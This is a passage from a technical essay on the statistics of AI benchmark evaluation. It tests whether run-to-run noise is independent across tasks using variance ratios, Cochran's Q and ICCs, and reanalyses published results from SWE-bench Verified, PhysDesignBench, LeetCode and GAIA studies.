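Wang sets out the algebra behind the shortcut in an appendix. Let A(xᵢ, ε) be a model's score on question i when the random seed is ε. The derivation has three steps:

1. The score of a run is (1/N) Σ A(xᵢ, ε). Its variance over different seeds is what an evaluator would see by rerunning the benchmark many times.
2. If the seed acts separately on each question, this variance equals (1/N²) Σ Var[A(xᵢ, εᵢ)]. The single seed ε has become a separate εᵢ for every question, and all the covariances between questions have dropped out.
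3. The sum divided by N is the average variance within a question, so the result is that average divided by N, which is the v/N of the independence formula.

Only the second step needs an assumption. Wang notes that when that assumption fails, the summed figure is still the variance of a score computed with a newly drawn seed for each question. It is not the variance of the scores that real reruns produce.

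When the assumption holds, adding up the variances of separate questions gives a much more precise estimate. Wang simulated 10,000 tables of 100 questions and 5 runs, in which every entry was a fair coin flip. For each table, he estimated the variance of a run's score both from the five whole-run scores and from the sum of the 100 within-question variances. Both estimates were right on average, but the one from whole-run scores was about 500 times more variable.

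The true standard deviation of a run's score in this table is 5 points. The five whole-run scores typically give an estimate between 1.7 and 8.3 points, while the sum of the per-question estimates gives one between 4.8 and 5.2. The sum's advantage is 500-fold. A factor of 100 comes from the number of questions, since each contributes its own estimate of the noise. The other factor of 5 arises because the questions behave like fair coins, whose squared deviations from the true mean are always the same size. For questions that a model passes 90 percent of the time, the advantage would still be about 33-fold.

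An evaluator with only three or five runs therefore has to choose between a precise estimate that assumes noise is independent across tasks and one that avoids the assumption but is nearly useless.

### One training run, one set of answers

Wang's condition holds for the seeds used when a finished model generates answers, but not for training seeds. A training seed sets the network's starting weights, among other things, so a good seed can improve many answers at once. Wang mentions the extreme case, in which a bad seed makes training fail completely.

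He also used a paired test to compare pairs of models that differ only in their training seed. If a seed's effects on different questions were independent, about 5 percent of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5 percent level. More did on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, which fits a shift from training that is shared across questions. Fewer did on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. That would fit negative correlation, with gains on some questions offset by losses on others. But each model appears in several pairs, so the counts are weaker evidence than they would be from the same number of independent pairs.

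The distinction matters for one of Wang's own examples. He follows two training runs, A and B, that start from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and tests them on SWE-bench Verified as training proceeds. With one answer per task, B leads A by 1.7 standard errors. When he averages each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the lead grows to 3.5 standard errors. This is good evidence that run B's models are better than run A's, but much weaker evidence that B's training method is better, because the same chance variation in a training run affects all five of its checkpoints. Showing that the method is better would require several training runs of each method.

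The same is true of the evolved agents in RecurSciBench, although no model weights change. The 24 evolved states come from four systems and six kinds of practice, so each combination was run only once. What an agent happens to learn can affect many test tasks. HyperAgents stored a rule to submit the simplest model when several are nearly tied, and Xu and colleagues trace one of its poor life-science results to that rule. EvoScientist learned to write a program that checks its own numbers, and did so in 38 of 60 test runs, up from 2 of 60 before practice. Repeating the practice might have taught either system something else. The standard errors cover only reruns of one frozen agent, but the claim that a kind of practice helps or hurts needs an error bar that also covers variation between repeats of the practice.

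### The same sum from different runs

The summed figure uses only the rows of the table of tasks by runs. In the made-up table of four tasks and four runs at the start, the agent failed task B in run 2 and task C in runs 2 and 3. The within-task variances are 0.25 for B, 0.33 for C and zero for the other two tasks. Combining these variances gives a standard deviation of 19 points for a run's score. The standard deviation calculated directly from the four run scores is 24 points.

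If C's two failures are moved to runs 1 and 3, the failures no longer coincide. The scores become 50, 50, 50 and 75 percent, and their standard deviation drops to 12.5 points. The summed figure is still 19 points, because rearranging results within a row doesn't change how often that task passes and so leaves every within-task variance the same.

Adding up the within-task variances counts only a fraction of the variance from a shift shared by all tasks. Let b be the variance of the shift, w the variance of each task's own noise, and N the number of tasks. Each within-task variance estimates b + w, so the sum gives (b + w)/N as the variance of the mean score, while the true variance is b + w/N. The formula therefore counts 1/N of the variance that the shift contributes, or 5 percent on 20 tasks.

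### Three runs of PhysDesignBench

A benchmark that publishes every task's score in every run allows both calculations. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) has 26 engineering tasks, most of them about optical chips. In the 16 Design tasks the agent develops its own solution, and in the 10 Reimplementation tasks it tries to reproduce a published device. Each result is scored from 0 to 1. To check repeatability, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on all 26 tasks.

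The average scores of the three runs were 0.321, 0.303 and 0.322. The table compares their standard deviation with the one calculated from the sum of the within-task variances. The last column gives the variance ratio, the observed variance of whole-run scores divided by the variance expected if tasks were independent.

| Tasks | SD of the three run averages | SD from summed variances | Variance ratio |
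|---|---|---|---|
| Design (16) | 0.0196 | 0.0178 | 1.21 |
| Reimplementation (10) | 0.0062 | 0.0113 | 0.30 |
| All (26) | 0.0106 | 0.0118 | 0.81 |

The average for the whole benchmark varies slightly less between runs than independence predicts. In the third run, the Design average was the highest of the three and the Reimplementation average the lowest, whereas a shift across the whole benchmark would move both in the same direction. But three run averages give a very poor estimate of a variance. If the tasks were independent, the ratio of the observed variance to the variance summed from separate tasks would fall between 0.03 and 3.7 in 95 percent of such experiments. The results are therefore consistent with a true variance between runs anywhere from a fifth of the summed figure to about 30 times as large.

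The sum of the within-task variances is less precise than you would expect from 78 results, because three Design tasks account for 70 percent of it. One of them, a device that separates eight channels of light, scored 0.340, 0.117 and 0.000. The sum is about as precise as a variance estimated from a dozen whole runs, which is still much more precise than one estimated from three.

Calculating the standard deviation of a 26-task average under independence requires the average within-task variance. For the data from Momeni and colleagues, the square root of that average variance is 0.060. The average within-task standard deviation they report is lower, at 0.039, because squaring the deviations gives a few very noisy tasks more weight in the variance. Dividing 0.039 by √26 by mistake gives 0.0076, which makes the observed 0.0106 look suspiciously large, with a variance ratio of 1.9.

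The paper also gives a 95 percent interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the average score on these 26 tasks, calculated by resampling the three runs separately within each task. Like METR's bootstrap, this method breaks any link between tasks in the same run. The interval is somewhat too narrow even for independent tasks, because resampling three values with replacement reproduces on average only two thirds of their variance. Correcting for this widens the interval to about 0.302 to 0.329. Wang warns of a similar bias in variance estimates from few answers per question. Adding questions does not remove it, because it has the same direction on every question. Momeni and colleagues rightly caution that their intervals do not predict the outcome of a new complete run.

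### Consistency and absolute agreement

Momeni and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.93, which sounds like evidence that the runs agree. An ICC can count a shift between runs as disagreement or ignore it, and they chose the version that ignores it. With σ² as the variance of expected scores across tasks, and b and w as above, the two versions are

consistency ICC = σ²/(σ² + w)

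absolute-agreement ICC = σ²/(σ² + b + w).

To estimate the consistency ICC, an analyst subtracts each run's average before measuring the remaining noise. If every score in the second run had been 0.1 lower, the subtraction would have removed the whole difference and the ICC would still be 0.93. Momeni and colleagues mention this property, which suits their aim of finding out whether the same tasks come out as hard or easy each time. The absolute-agreement ICC includes such a shift in its denominator. It is also 0.93 when calculated from their published scores, as expected if the run averages differ by no more than chance would produce.

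A high ICC of either kind is no reason to trust an error bar that adds up the noise of separate tasks, because even the absolute-agreement version is insensitive to a shift shared by all the tasks in a run. Suppose the runs had contained a shared shift with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviation of a run's average would have risen from about 0.012 to 0.032, and the summed error bars would have been much too narrow. The absolute-agreement ICC would have dropped only from 0.93 to 0.92. It describes the score of a single task, and a shift of 0.03 is small compared with the differences in difficulty between tasks. The same shift would dominate the noise in the average over 26 tasks.

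### Excess variance on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a paper for a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Buran and Čadek report more variation than independent draws should produce. They analysed results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use by agents. They started from the Rasch model, in which an agent's log-odds of passing a task equal its ability minus the task's difficulty. They then replaced the binomial distribution of passes with a beta-binomial one, which lets the success probability vary around the model's prediction. This improved the fit markedly on both benchmarks. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but Buran and Čadek conclude that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty.

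If an agent runs n times on a task and the model predicts success probability p, the beta-binomial variance of the number of passes is

np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)).

A small κ means a large excess over the binomial variance np(1 − p). The formula resembles the design effect, with 1/(κ + 1) as the correlation. But this correlation is between repeated runs of one task, given the model's prediction for that task, not between different tasks in one run.

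A shared shift that changes with every run produces no excess variance of this kind. The n results on one task are still independent, and each has the same average success probability, so the number of passes stays binomial. If the shift lasts a whole session and affects all tasks alike, it will mostly appear in the model as higher or lower ability. Excess variance can come from luck shared by the runs of one task, such as a task environment that stays faulty all day, or from a wrong prediction of p.

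A small example shows how easily the second can happen. Two agents attempt each of two tasks ten times. Agent A passes task 1 nine times and task 2 once, and agent B does the reverse. Both agents have the same total number of passes, and so do both tasks, so the Rasch model predicts a 50 percent success rate for each agent on each task, or five passes with a standard deviation of 1.6. All four counts differ from that prediction by four. A κ of about 0.7 accounts for these differences, even if every attempt was independent and the agents just have different strengths.

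The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about how much whole-run scores vary. If A's true success rates are 0.9 and 0.1, its noise variance is 0.09 per task, not the 0.25 implied by the Rasch model with binomial noise. Its score should then vary less from run to run than that model predicts, whereas noise shared across tasks would make it vary more. Counts of passes cannot be used to tell the explanations apart, because they don't show which results came from the same run.

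Indirect evidence favours the explanation that the model of difficulty is poor. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can rediscover real security flaws in software, repeated the comparison on its own data. The beta-binomial version predicted held-out results better by 155 units of log predictive density, with a standard error of 21, and the paper attributes this to correlation between repeated passes. The fit did not improve when the model allowed some flaws to separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others. That rules out one kind of misfit, but not the kind in the example above, where each agent has its own strengths. A related study that the paper describes needed three dimensions of skill to model how 50 models did on 50 such flaws, which suggests that a single scale of ability is too simple.

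Others doubt such models more generally. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) observe that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that statisticians designed these models for. Wang cites two earlier studies that found they work poorly on language models. He also shows that a beta distribution can arise without any dependence between runs. On MATH-500, where he had about 1,000 answers per question and model, the questions' success rates closely follow a beta distribution with a κ of about 1. An analyst who ignored difficulty would find a huge excess of variation in the counts, all of it due to lasting differences between questions.

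Beta models also tend to assume that measurement noise is independent across tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which fits mixtures of beta distributions to evaluations with few trials, lists its assumption of conditional independence as a limitation.

Shared noise is therefore probably not the main source of the excess that Buran and Čadek found. Their warning still holds for the task-population question if the excess reflects agents' particular strengths, because an agent's results on new tasks will then be harder to predict than the Rasch model implies. But the excess gives no reason to widen the error bar for a rerun on the same tasks. Looking for shared noise in such reruns would require the score of each complete run, from far more than three runs.

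## SWE-bench Verified: does the spread between runs match independence?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They describe the ten runs as independent of one another, but they did not test whether the noise is independent across tasks within a run. In an approximate test based on their published figures, scores vary between runs about as much as they would if the noise were independent across tasks, with a hint of extra variation when the models ran at temperature 0.

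### Sixty thousand attempts

The study covers three openly available models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with further training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used in DeepSWE-preview's training. Each model ran in each scaffold at its developers' recommended temperature and at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable next word. Each of the 12 resulting configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts, which the paper calls trajectories.

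Across configurations, the standard deviation of the ten run scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0 scored between 60.6 and 66.6 percent. A reported gain of two or three points from single runs may therefore be noise. The researchers calculate that detecting a true difference of 2 points between two agents 80 percent of the time requires about 9 runs of each, and detecting a difference of 1 point requires 36.

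These run counts assume that runs are independent of one another, but not that noise is independent across tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues start from the observed spread of whole-run scores, which already includes any shift that changes from run to run. They also checked whether the scores look normally distributed, and 11 of the 12 configurations passed, but scores that contain a normally distributed shared shift would pass too.

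Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation stayed the same for DeepSWE-preview and rose for the other two models, in both scaffolds. Tiny numerical differences on the servers are enough to change a word occasionally, and since an agent reads its earlier words before writing the next ones, one changed word can affect the rest of the run.

Attempts at the same task therefore separate early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two attempts first differed at a median of token 5 (a token is a word or part of one) at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. On one Django task, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 agreed for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and later inserted its code where it broke the program's syntax, while the second searched a whole directory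 and solved the task.

This mechanism favours independence. Each task is a separate conversation, and a tiny disturbance can turn failure into success on one task and success into failure on another, so the effects mostly cancel in the average. But early divergence doesn't rule out causes that push most tasks the same way, such as frequent timeouts or a provider's switch to a weaker version of the model.

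### How much spread independence predicts

If run noise is independent, the variance of a run's score is v/N, where v is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks. The paper doesn't report v, but two of its other measures nearly determine it.

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the benchmark. Its counterpart pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a task that an agent solved in c of R runs, the estimates count the possible selections of k runs:

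pass@k = 1 − C(R − c, k)/C(R, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(R, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An agent that solved a task in 8 of 10 runs has a pass@5 of 1, because any five runs include at least three successes. Its pass^5 is 56/252, or about 0.22. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary score.

Either pass@2 or pass^2, combined with pass@1, would give v exactly. Two independent attempts at a task with success probability p both succeed with probability p², so pass@1 − pass^2 is the average of p − p² over the tasks, which is v. The difference pass@2 − pass@1 also equals v. Bjarnason and colleagues report values only for k = 1 and k = 5, so calculating v from their paper requires an assumption about how success probabilities are distributed across tasks.

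The beta distribution is a natural choice, since it can place many tasks near 0 and 1 and few in between. It has a mean p̄ and a concentration κ, and a smaller κ pushes more tasks toward the two ends. Under this distribution,

pass^5 = the product of (p̄κ + j)/(κ + j) for j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

v = p̄(1 − p̄)κ/(κ + 1).

The same product with 1 − p̄ in place of p̄ gives 1 − pass@5. The agent's score fixes p̄, so pass@5 and pass^5 each give a value of κ. If the two values are far apart, the beta distribution fits badly.

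Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0.2 scores 63.5 percent, with a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent. Pass@5 gives κ = 0.38 and v = 0.064, and pass^5 gives κ = 0.41 and v = 0.068. The average v, 0.066, gives a predicted standard deviation of √(0.066/500), or 1.15 points, and the observed standard deviation over ten runs was 1.1 points. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 scores 34.4 percent, with a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. The predicted standard deviation is 1.3 to 1.4 points, and the observed one is 1.5.

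The result doesn't depend much on assuming a beta distribution, because the three published figures limit v under any distribution. The largest possible v occurs if the agent always solves some tasks, never solves others and solves all the rest at one common rate. The smallest occurs if the tasks have only two success rates, neither of them 0 or 1. These extremes give 1.20 and 1.07 points for Devstral-2, and 1.41 and 1.29 for DeepSWE-preview.

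### Why the binomial formula is the wrong yardstick

Many evaluators would instead compare the observed spread with the binomial formula, √(p̄(1 − p̄)/N). For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the formula gives 2.15 points, almost twice the observed 1.1. As with LiveMCPBench, this figure is only an upper limit because the tasks differ in difficulty.

A small experiment in *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows that run noise can be concentrated in some tasks. The experiment ran one configuration of GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 scenario-persona combinations. The agent passed formal verification in all five runs on 15 combinations, failed in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Passing or failing this check accounted for about 60 percent of the variance in the overall quality score.

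The binomial variance is higher than independence predicts, so the observed variance can fall below it even when the noise is substantially correlated. Across the twelve configurations on SWE-bench Verified, the observed variance averages about half the binomial value, but this doesn't show that the noise is independent. The variance of Devstral-2's scores, for example, could be 3.5 times what independence predicts before it reached the binomial value. A noise correlation of 0.005, or a shared shift with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, would produce that increase.

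A rule of thumb only partly solves the problem. Wang found that a beta distribution with κ = 1 describes many evaluations well, and with κ = 1, v is half of p̄(1 − p̄). The rule fits Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, where κ is between 0.94 and 1.05. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, it predicts a spread of 1.5 points, which is still about a third too high.

### The variance-ratio test

An evaluator who has the full table of tasks by runs doesn't need a beta distribution. The test has five steps:

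1. Calculate the score of each run and the sample variance of the R scores, dividing by R − 1.
2. Calculate the sample variance of each task's R results, add these variances up and divide by N². This is the variance that independence predicts.
3. Divide the first variance by the second to get the variance ratio, which should be near 1 if run noise is independent.
4. Multiply the ratio by R − 1 and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten runs, independent tasks give a ratio above 1.88 only 5 percent of the time.
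5. Estimate the noise correlation ρ as (ratio − 1)/(N − 1).

For pass-or-fail results, the number in step 4 is identical to Cochran's Q, a statistic from 1950 for testing whether several treatments succeed equally often on the same subjects. Here the runs are the treatments and the tasks are the subjects. According to the manual for IMSL, a statistical software library, the null hypothesis is that each subject has the same probability of success under every treatment. A shared shift violates this hypothesis by making all the tasks easier in one run than in another.

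The manual recommends at least five subjects per treatment for the chi-squared approximation and calls this conservative. Here the runs are the treatments and the tasks are the subjects, so ten runs would need 50 tasks. Tasks with the same result in every run carry no information for the test, so it is safer to count only tasks whose results vary between runs.

A second version of the test avoids the approximation by shuffling the run labels. The evaluator shuffles each task's R results across runs, independently of the other tasks, and recalculates the variance of the run scores. This keeps each task's pass rate but removes any link between tasks in the same run. After, say, 9,999 shuffles, the p-value is the share of the 10,000 tables of results, including the original, whose run scores vary at least as much as the original's.

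In the made-up table of four tasks and four runs, the variance ratio is 1.57 because tasks B and C both failed in run 2. B's single failure can fall in any of four runs and C's two failures in any of six pairs of runs, so there are 24 equally likely arrangements. The ratio is 1.57 in the 12 arrangements where B and C fail in the same run, and 0.43 in the other 12. Half of all arrangements therefore have a ratio at least as high as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.5 and the table gives no evidence of shared noise.

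Shuffling also works for scores between 0 and 1, and for benchmarks on which a few tasks account for most of the noise. Both versions require many tasks, many runs, and a record of which results came from the same run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a follow-up on coding agents, has 52 runs for each pairing it tested, but all on a single task, so its data measure one row of the table very precisely but contain no information about ρ.

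### The test on eleven configurations

The paper gives pass@5 and pass^5 for eleven of its twelve configurations. The scores and observed standard deviations in the table below come from Bjarnason and colleagues. The other columns are new calculations from their published figures, with v averaged over the two beta fits. All standard deviations are in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Score (%) | Observed SD | SD if independent | Binomial SD | Variance ratio |
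|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.66 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 1.03 | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 1.35 | 1.91 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.85 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 1.80 | 0.71 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 1.36 | 2.12 | 1.22 |
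| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 2.15 | 0.92 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 1.17 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 1.54 | 2.13 | 0.95 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0 | 35.4 | 1.7 | 1.56 | 2.14 | 1.19 |

None of the eleven ratios is unusual on its own. With ten runs and independent tasks, 95 percent of ratios would fall between 0.30 and 2.11, and all eleven do.

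Their average, 1.21, is more informative. Independent tasks would produce an average at least this high about 7 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the true ratio runs from 0.94 to 1.64, which corresponds to a ρ between just below zero and 0.0013. At the upper end, the shared shift would have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, or five tasks out of 500. If the true ratio is 1.21, error bars that assume independence are about 10 percent too narrow.

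The evidence could be somewhat weaker or stronger. The published figures allow an average ratio from 1.12 to 1.34, depending on how success probabilities are distributed across tasks. The calculation also assumes that the published figures are sample standard deviations, which divide by nine for ten runs. Some software divides by ten by default. If the published figures were computed that way, the average ratio would be 1.35, and chance would produce one that high only about 1 percent of the time. An exact test on the per-task results would settle both points.

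Most of the excess comes from temperature 0, where the six ratios average 1.46, compared with 0.92 for the five at the recommended temperatures. Bjarnason and colleagues call it counter-intuitive that scores vary at least as much at temperature 0. The beta fits make this more puzzling, because v is almost the same at both temperatures for Qwen3-32B and Devstral-2. The average over 500 tasks therefore varies more at temperature 0 even though the individual tasks are no noisier.

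A shared shift would produce this pattern, but chance could too. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, and a gap this large between the two groups of ratios would arise by chance about one time in eight. Grouping the ratios by temperature after seeing them also makes a large gap easier to find. The pattern is worth testing on new runs, but the evidence is too weak to justify wider error bars at temperature 0.

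The ratios are about the same for the local models and the remote one. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on local hardware and used Devstral-2 through Mistral's online service, where changes outside the evaluator's control seem more likely. The average ratio is 1.20 for the local models and 1.23 for Devstral-2.

### How small a correlation the test can detect

A ratio near 1 is good evidence of independence only if the test would probably have detected a larger true ratio. With ten runs, the result is significant when the observed ratio exceeds 1.88. If the tasks were independent, the observed ratio would have an 80% chance of exceeding 0.60. A true ratio of λ multiplies that 0.60 by λ, so λ must be about 1.88/0.60, or 3.1, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

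The next table repeats this calculation for other numbers of runs, for a benchmark of 500 tasks with v = 0.08:

| Runs | Detectable variance ratio | Noise correlation ρ | SD of the shared shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.4 | 0.025 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.010 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.004 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.002 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 12 configurations of 10 | 1.4 | 0.0008 | 0.8 |

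A correlation that doubles the variance of an agent's score can thus easily go undetected in ten runs. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0.2, the observed spread of 1.1 points nearly matches the 1.15 expected under independence, but this match is weak evidence of independence by itself. Shuffling the labels doesn't strengthen that evidence, since it uses the same run scores.

Pooling configurations helps a lot, but only if they have similar correlations. If one configuration in twelve had a true ratio of 3 and the rest had 1, the average would be about 1.17, and the pooled test would probably not detect the one high ratio.

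The same shift is easier to detect in an agent whose results on each task vary less between runs. The best current models solve most of the benchmark, far more than the models in this study, and probably have a smaller v. With v = 0.02, the standard deviation under independence would be 0.63 points. A shared shift with a standard deviation of one point would then give a variance ratio of 3.5, which ten runs would usually reveal. The error bar from the independence formula would be just over half as wide as it should be.

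### What all ten runs have in common

The variance-ratio test compares runs with one another, so it can't detect an error that is the same in all of them, such as one caused by a faulty task. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation page that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks have errors. If a unit test wrongly rejects a correct repair, it will do so in every run. This permanently lowers that task's pᵢ but adds no noise between runs, so ten runs could have identical scores that are all several points too low as a measure of coding skill.

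A shift that affects every run in a session equally also does not show up in the spread between those runs, as in the earlier 500-task example. Suppose Devstral-2's score shifted between sessions with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An evaluator who made all ten runs in one session would calculate a standard error of 0.36 points for their mean, but the correct standard error for estimating performance in an ordinary session would be 1.54 points.

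The study contains some indirect evidence against large session shifts. Qwen3-32B's mean scores at the two temperatures differed by 0.0 points in nano-agent and 1.6 points in R2E-Gym, and Devstral-2's differed by 0.3 and 0.5 points. If each configuration had its own session and temperature made no difference to these models, session shifts with a standard deviation above 1.4 points would produce four differences this small less than 5 percent of the time. The argument fails if both temperatures ran side by side, because any shift would then have affected both scores. It could also fail if a real effect of temperature offset the shifts. Temperature can matter, since DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 in nano-agent and 15 points lower in R2E-Gym.

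## Coding problems run five times: tests based on run labels

In their LeetCode study, Zhou and colleagues explicitly checked whether results from the same run rise and fall together, and found no sign that they do. But the run numbers in their data are only labels on requests that the model providers may have processed in any order, so the check could easily have missed shared noise.

The study covers single-turn coding, not agents. A model reads a problem and writes one Python program, and LeetCode's official judge runs it against hidden tests. Each of 16 models attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. The study dropped one of the original 100 problems because GPT-4.1's five requests for it returned nothing, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 judged results. The summary figures exclude two models whose settings were not comparable with the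 rest.

### Pooling the runs

An evaluator who pools a model's 495 results for one prompt uses the binomial variance p̄(1 − p̄)/495, where p̄ is the model's overall pass rate. For GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6 percent with the detailed prompt, this gives a 95 percent interval 8.6 points wide. Zhou and colleagues put the correct width at 18.2 points for new problems of this kind and 4.1 points for these 99 problems. For the median model, the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for these 99.

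Both errors follow from the median ICC of 0.744. A single result has variance p̄(1 − p̄), and the ICC is the share of that variance that comes from lasting differences between problems.

- For new problems, the five results on one problem partly repeat the same information. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or 3.98, and its square root is 1.99, close to the measured 2.05. The 495 results are worth about 124 results on separate problems.
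- For the fixed set, only run noise counts, and it makes up 1 − 0.744, or 0.256, of the total variance. The pooled interval is therefore too wide by a factor of 1/√0.256, or 1.98, close to the measured 1.96.

Zhou and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data modelled on three of the systems, with 1,000 datasets for each. The table shows how often a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value, as a range over the three systems.

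| Interval | New problems (%) | Same 99 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 495 trials | 60.2–71.5 | 99.6–100 |
| Resampling problems, then runs | 94.9–95.6 | 100 |
| Run noise only | 11.7–48.4 | 91.3–94.5 |

The simulation draws each result separately, so its coverage figures hold only if run noise is independent. With a typical v of 0.05, the standard error of a model's average on the fixed set is 1.0 point. If conditions on the day also shifted all the results together, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the last interval would contain the model's score on an ordinary day only about 83 percent of the time.

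The pooled formula also appears in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, where Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues recommend it for the standard error of an agent's accuracy. A later formula in the same paper, though, correctly separates the variance between tasks from the variance between runs. The team ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tool use. For GPT-5 with web search on the easiest level, the ICC was 0.774. The design effect is then 1 + 63 × 0.774, or about 50, so the pooled interval is about seven times too narrow for estimating accuracy on new questions.

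*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses an extreme case to show that more runs make the error worse. If every rerun gives the same results, the reruns add no information, yet a test that counts them as new trials can reach any level of significance. Suppose one model solves 12 problems that a second model fails, and the second solves 6 that the first fails. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.24. Five identical copies of the data turn the counts into 60 and 30, and the p-value drops to about 0.002.

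With correct intervals for new problems, Zhou and colleagues could separate only 3 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard. For the fixed set of problems, their published scores and variances are enough to separate 9 pairs. That count assumes that run noise is independent. It also assumes that scores did not shift from day to day, because the models ran on different days between 23 March and 6 April 2026. If each model's score had its own shift with a standard deviation of 1 point, only 7 or 8 pairs would remain separate.

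Repeating runs adds little precision when estimating performance on new problems. However many runs are made, the variance of a single-run score falls by a factor of at most 1 + v/σ², where σ² is the variance of success probabilities between problems. The median of this limit is 1.34, at which the interval can shrink by at most 14 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat a run is to estimate v, which is needed to calculate the interval for the fixed set.

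### Cochran's Q on a small table

To look for shared noise, Zhou and colleagues asked whether some run labels have higher pass rates than others. They used Cochran's Q, which equals the variance ratio from the SWE-bench test multiplied by the number of runs minus one. Here is a made-up example with six problems and five labels:

| Problem | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Label 5 | Passes |
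|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 15 |

Let Gⱼ be the number of passes with label j, Ḡ the average of these numbers, Lᵢ the number of passes on problem i, and R the number of labels. In this notation, Soetewey (2026), in *Cochran's Q test in R*, gives the statistic as

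Q = R(R − 1) Σ(Gⱼ − Ḡ)² / (R ΣLᵢ − ΣLᵢ²).

The average label has 3 passes, and the five labels deviate from it by 1, 1, −2, 1 and −1. The squares add up to 8. In the denominator, ΣLᵢ is 15 and ΣLᵢ² is 55, so

Q = 5 × 4 × 8 / (75 − 55) = 8.

A chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom exceeds 8 about 9 percent of the time. The exact figure, from all 2,500 ways of rearranging the results within each row, is 12 percent. The approximation is also too low in *Cochran's Test*, a worked example from Washington University in St. Louis with 12 newborns and four ways of soothing them. It gives a p-value of 0.30, while shuffling gives 0.33.

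Q rises when failures on different problems fall under the same label. If B's failure moves from label 3 to label 1, Q drops from 8 to 4, even though B still passes four times out of five. Q cannot detect a disturbance whose effects on different problems cancel, because the column totals stay the same.

Soetewey lists independence between subjects among the test's assumptions. The subjects here are the problems, and their independence is in doubt. A high Q can therefore mean either that one label is consistently better or that the noise is correlated within runs. An evaluator can treat both as a shared shift.

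Problems A and F have no effect on Q. Tate and Brown (1970) say in *Note on the cochran Q test* that overlooking this is the most common mistake in accounts of the test. In the LeetCode data, only about 20 problems affect Q for a typical model.

### The results for run labels

Over the 14 comparable models, Q sums to 42.7 for the detailed prompt (p = 0.90) and 53.8 for the minimal one (p = 0.56). Independent noise would produce a sum of about 56, because each model contributes four degrees of freedom. The smallest p-value in the 28 individual tests, one per model and prompt, was 0.079, and chance alone would usually produce a smaller one.

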